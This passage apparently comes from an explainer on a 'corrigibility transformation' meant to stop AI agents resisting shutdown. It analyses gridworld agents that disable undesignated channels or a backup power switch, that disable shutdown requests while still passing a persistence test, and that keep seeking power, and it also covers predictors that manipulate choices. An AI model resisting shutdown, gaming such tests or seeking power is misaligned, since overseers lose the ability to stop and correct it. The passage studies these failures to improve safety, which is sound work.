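A MONA agent learns only plans that its overseer expects to be good, so it misses good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss, and don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited. The corrigibility transformation in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* uses the agent's own predictions to avoid the loss. But the agent may then carry out a harmful plan that nobody understands, and people can stop it only if they realise in time that they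 should.

### Conditions on the trained system

Errors in the agent's value estimates never cancel the bonus for accepting, because Hudson uses the same estimate to score accepting and refusing. But they can still make the agent choose the detour. The gap between the two routes is γ − γ², which is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99, so the estimates need to be more accurate when the original goal discounts the future less.

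The agent must also learn what happens after it refuses a shutdown request. Most of its experience helps, since accepting and refusing lead to the same results when no request arrives. But after a request, only actual refusals provide evidence, and a well-trained agent never refuses. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* therefore accepts that some refusals must take effect, and conjectures that their frequency could fall to zero over time. If these refusals are independent of each other, people can repeat an urgent request until it succeeds.

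Nobody can check predictions for actions the agent doesn't take, which allows a separate kind of manipulation. The predictor might undervalue some actions to steer the agent towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from influencing the agent's choice.

A harder condition is that training must produce an agent that cares only about its present reward. In a public exchange about the method, a reader objected that trained systems may not pursue reward at all, and that they might not follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to count only what its present choice causes. An agent that thinks of itself as choosing a policy for every step might resist shutdown because following that policy earlier would have improved its present position. Hudson replied that training could select for causal reasoning but was not sure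 the result would be robust, and *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* lists this assumption among the theory's biggest limitations.

Hudson answered that the method doesn't need an agent that pursues reward. Training on the transformed reward reinforces accepting requests at every step and never reinforces giving up reward to avoid them, so it should also work on a system that only learns habits. The gridworld results support this for small networks. No independent group appears to have replicated them, and nobody appears to have trained a language model on the transformed reward.

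If training fails, the designers will have built a system that they cannot trust and that can refuse shutdown without penalty. They could keep a separate power switch in reserve, but it would be an undesignated channel, so the agent would have the same reason to disable it as the gridworld agents had to disable the undesignated tile. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* expresses the hope that the agent will expect people to use the designated channels first and so have less need to interfere with the others.

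Even for designated channels, the theorem does not rule out resistance that does not lower the agent's score. If pressing the corridor's button took no extra time, both routes would score 0.9 + δ and the agent might take either. Hudson therefore advises designers to set up the channels so that disrupting them lowers the score. A misplaced reward could instead make the agent prefer to resist. If stepping on the button earned it 0.2, the detour would score 0.99 + δ, and the agent would disable the requests on its way to the target while still passing the persistence test.

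The transformation doesn't remove the original goal's other incentives to seek power. In the four-endings example with a reward of 1 at A, entering the hub scores 8.1 + δ and choosing D scores δ, so the agent still enters the hub. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* gives the example of an AI system that still tries to take over the world to make paperclips, but stops partway when someone says "please stop".

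| Test | Result for the corrigibility transformation |
|---|---|
| No incentive to prevent shutdown, including by refusing | Passes for designated channels if blocking them has a cost; fails for other channels |
| No incentive to cause shutdown | Passes, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives |
| Little lost performance | Passes up to the first request, though the agent ignores the risk of shutdown in its plans |
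| No need to list every way of resisting | Passes, but designers must specify the designated channels |
| Computable | Needs estimates of what happens after a refusal, and so some real refusals |
| Passed on to agents it creates | Passes only in the extended version, which needs a definition of creating an agent and a working chain of vetoes |
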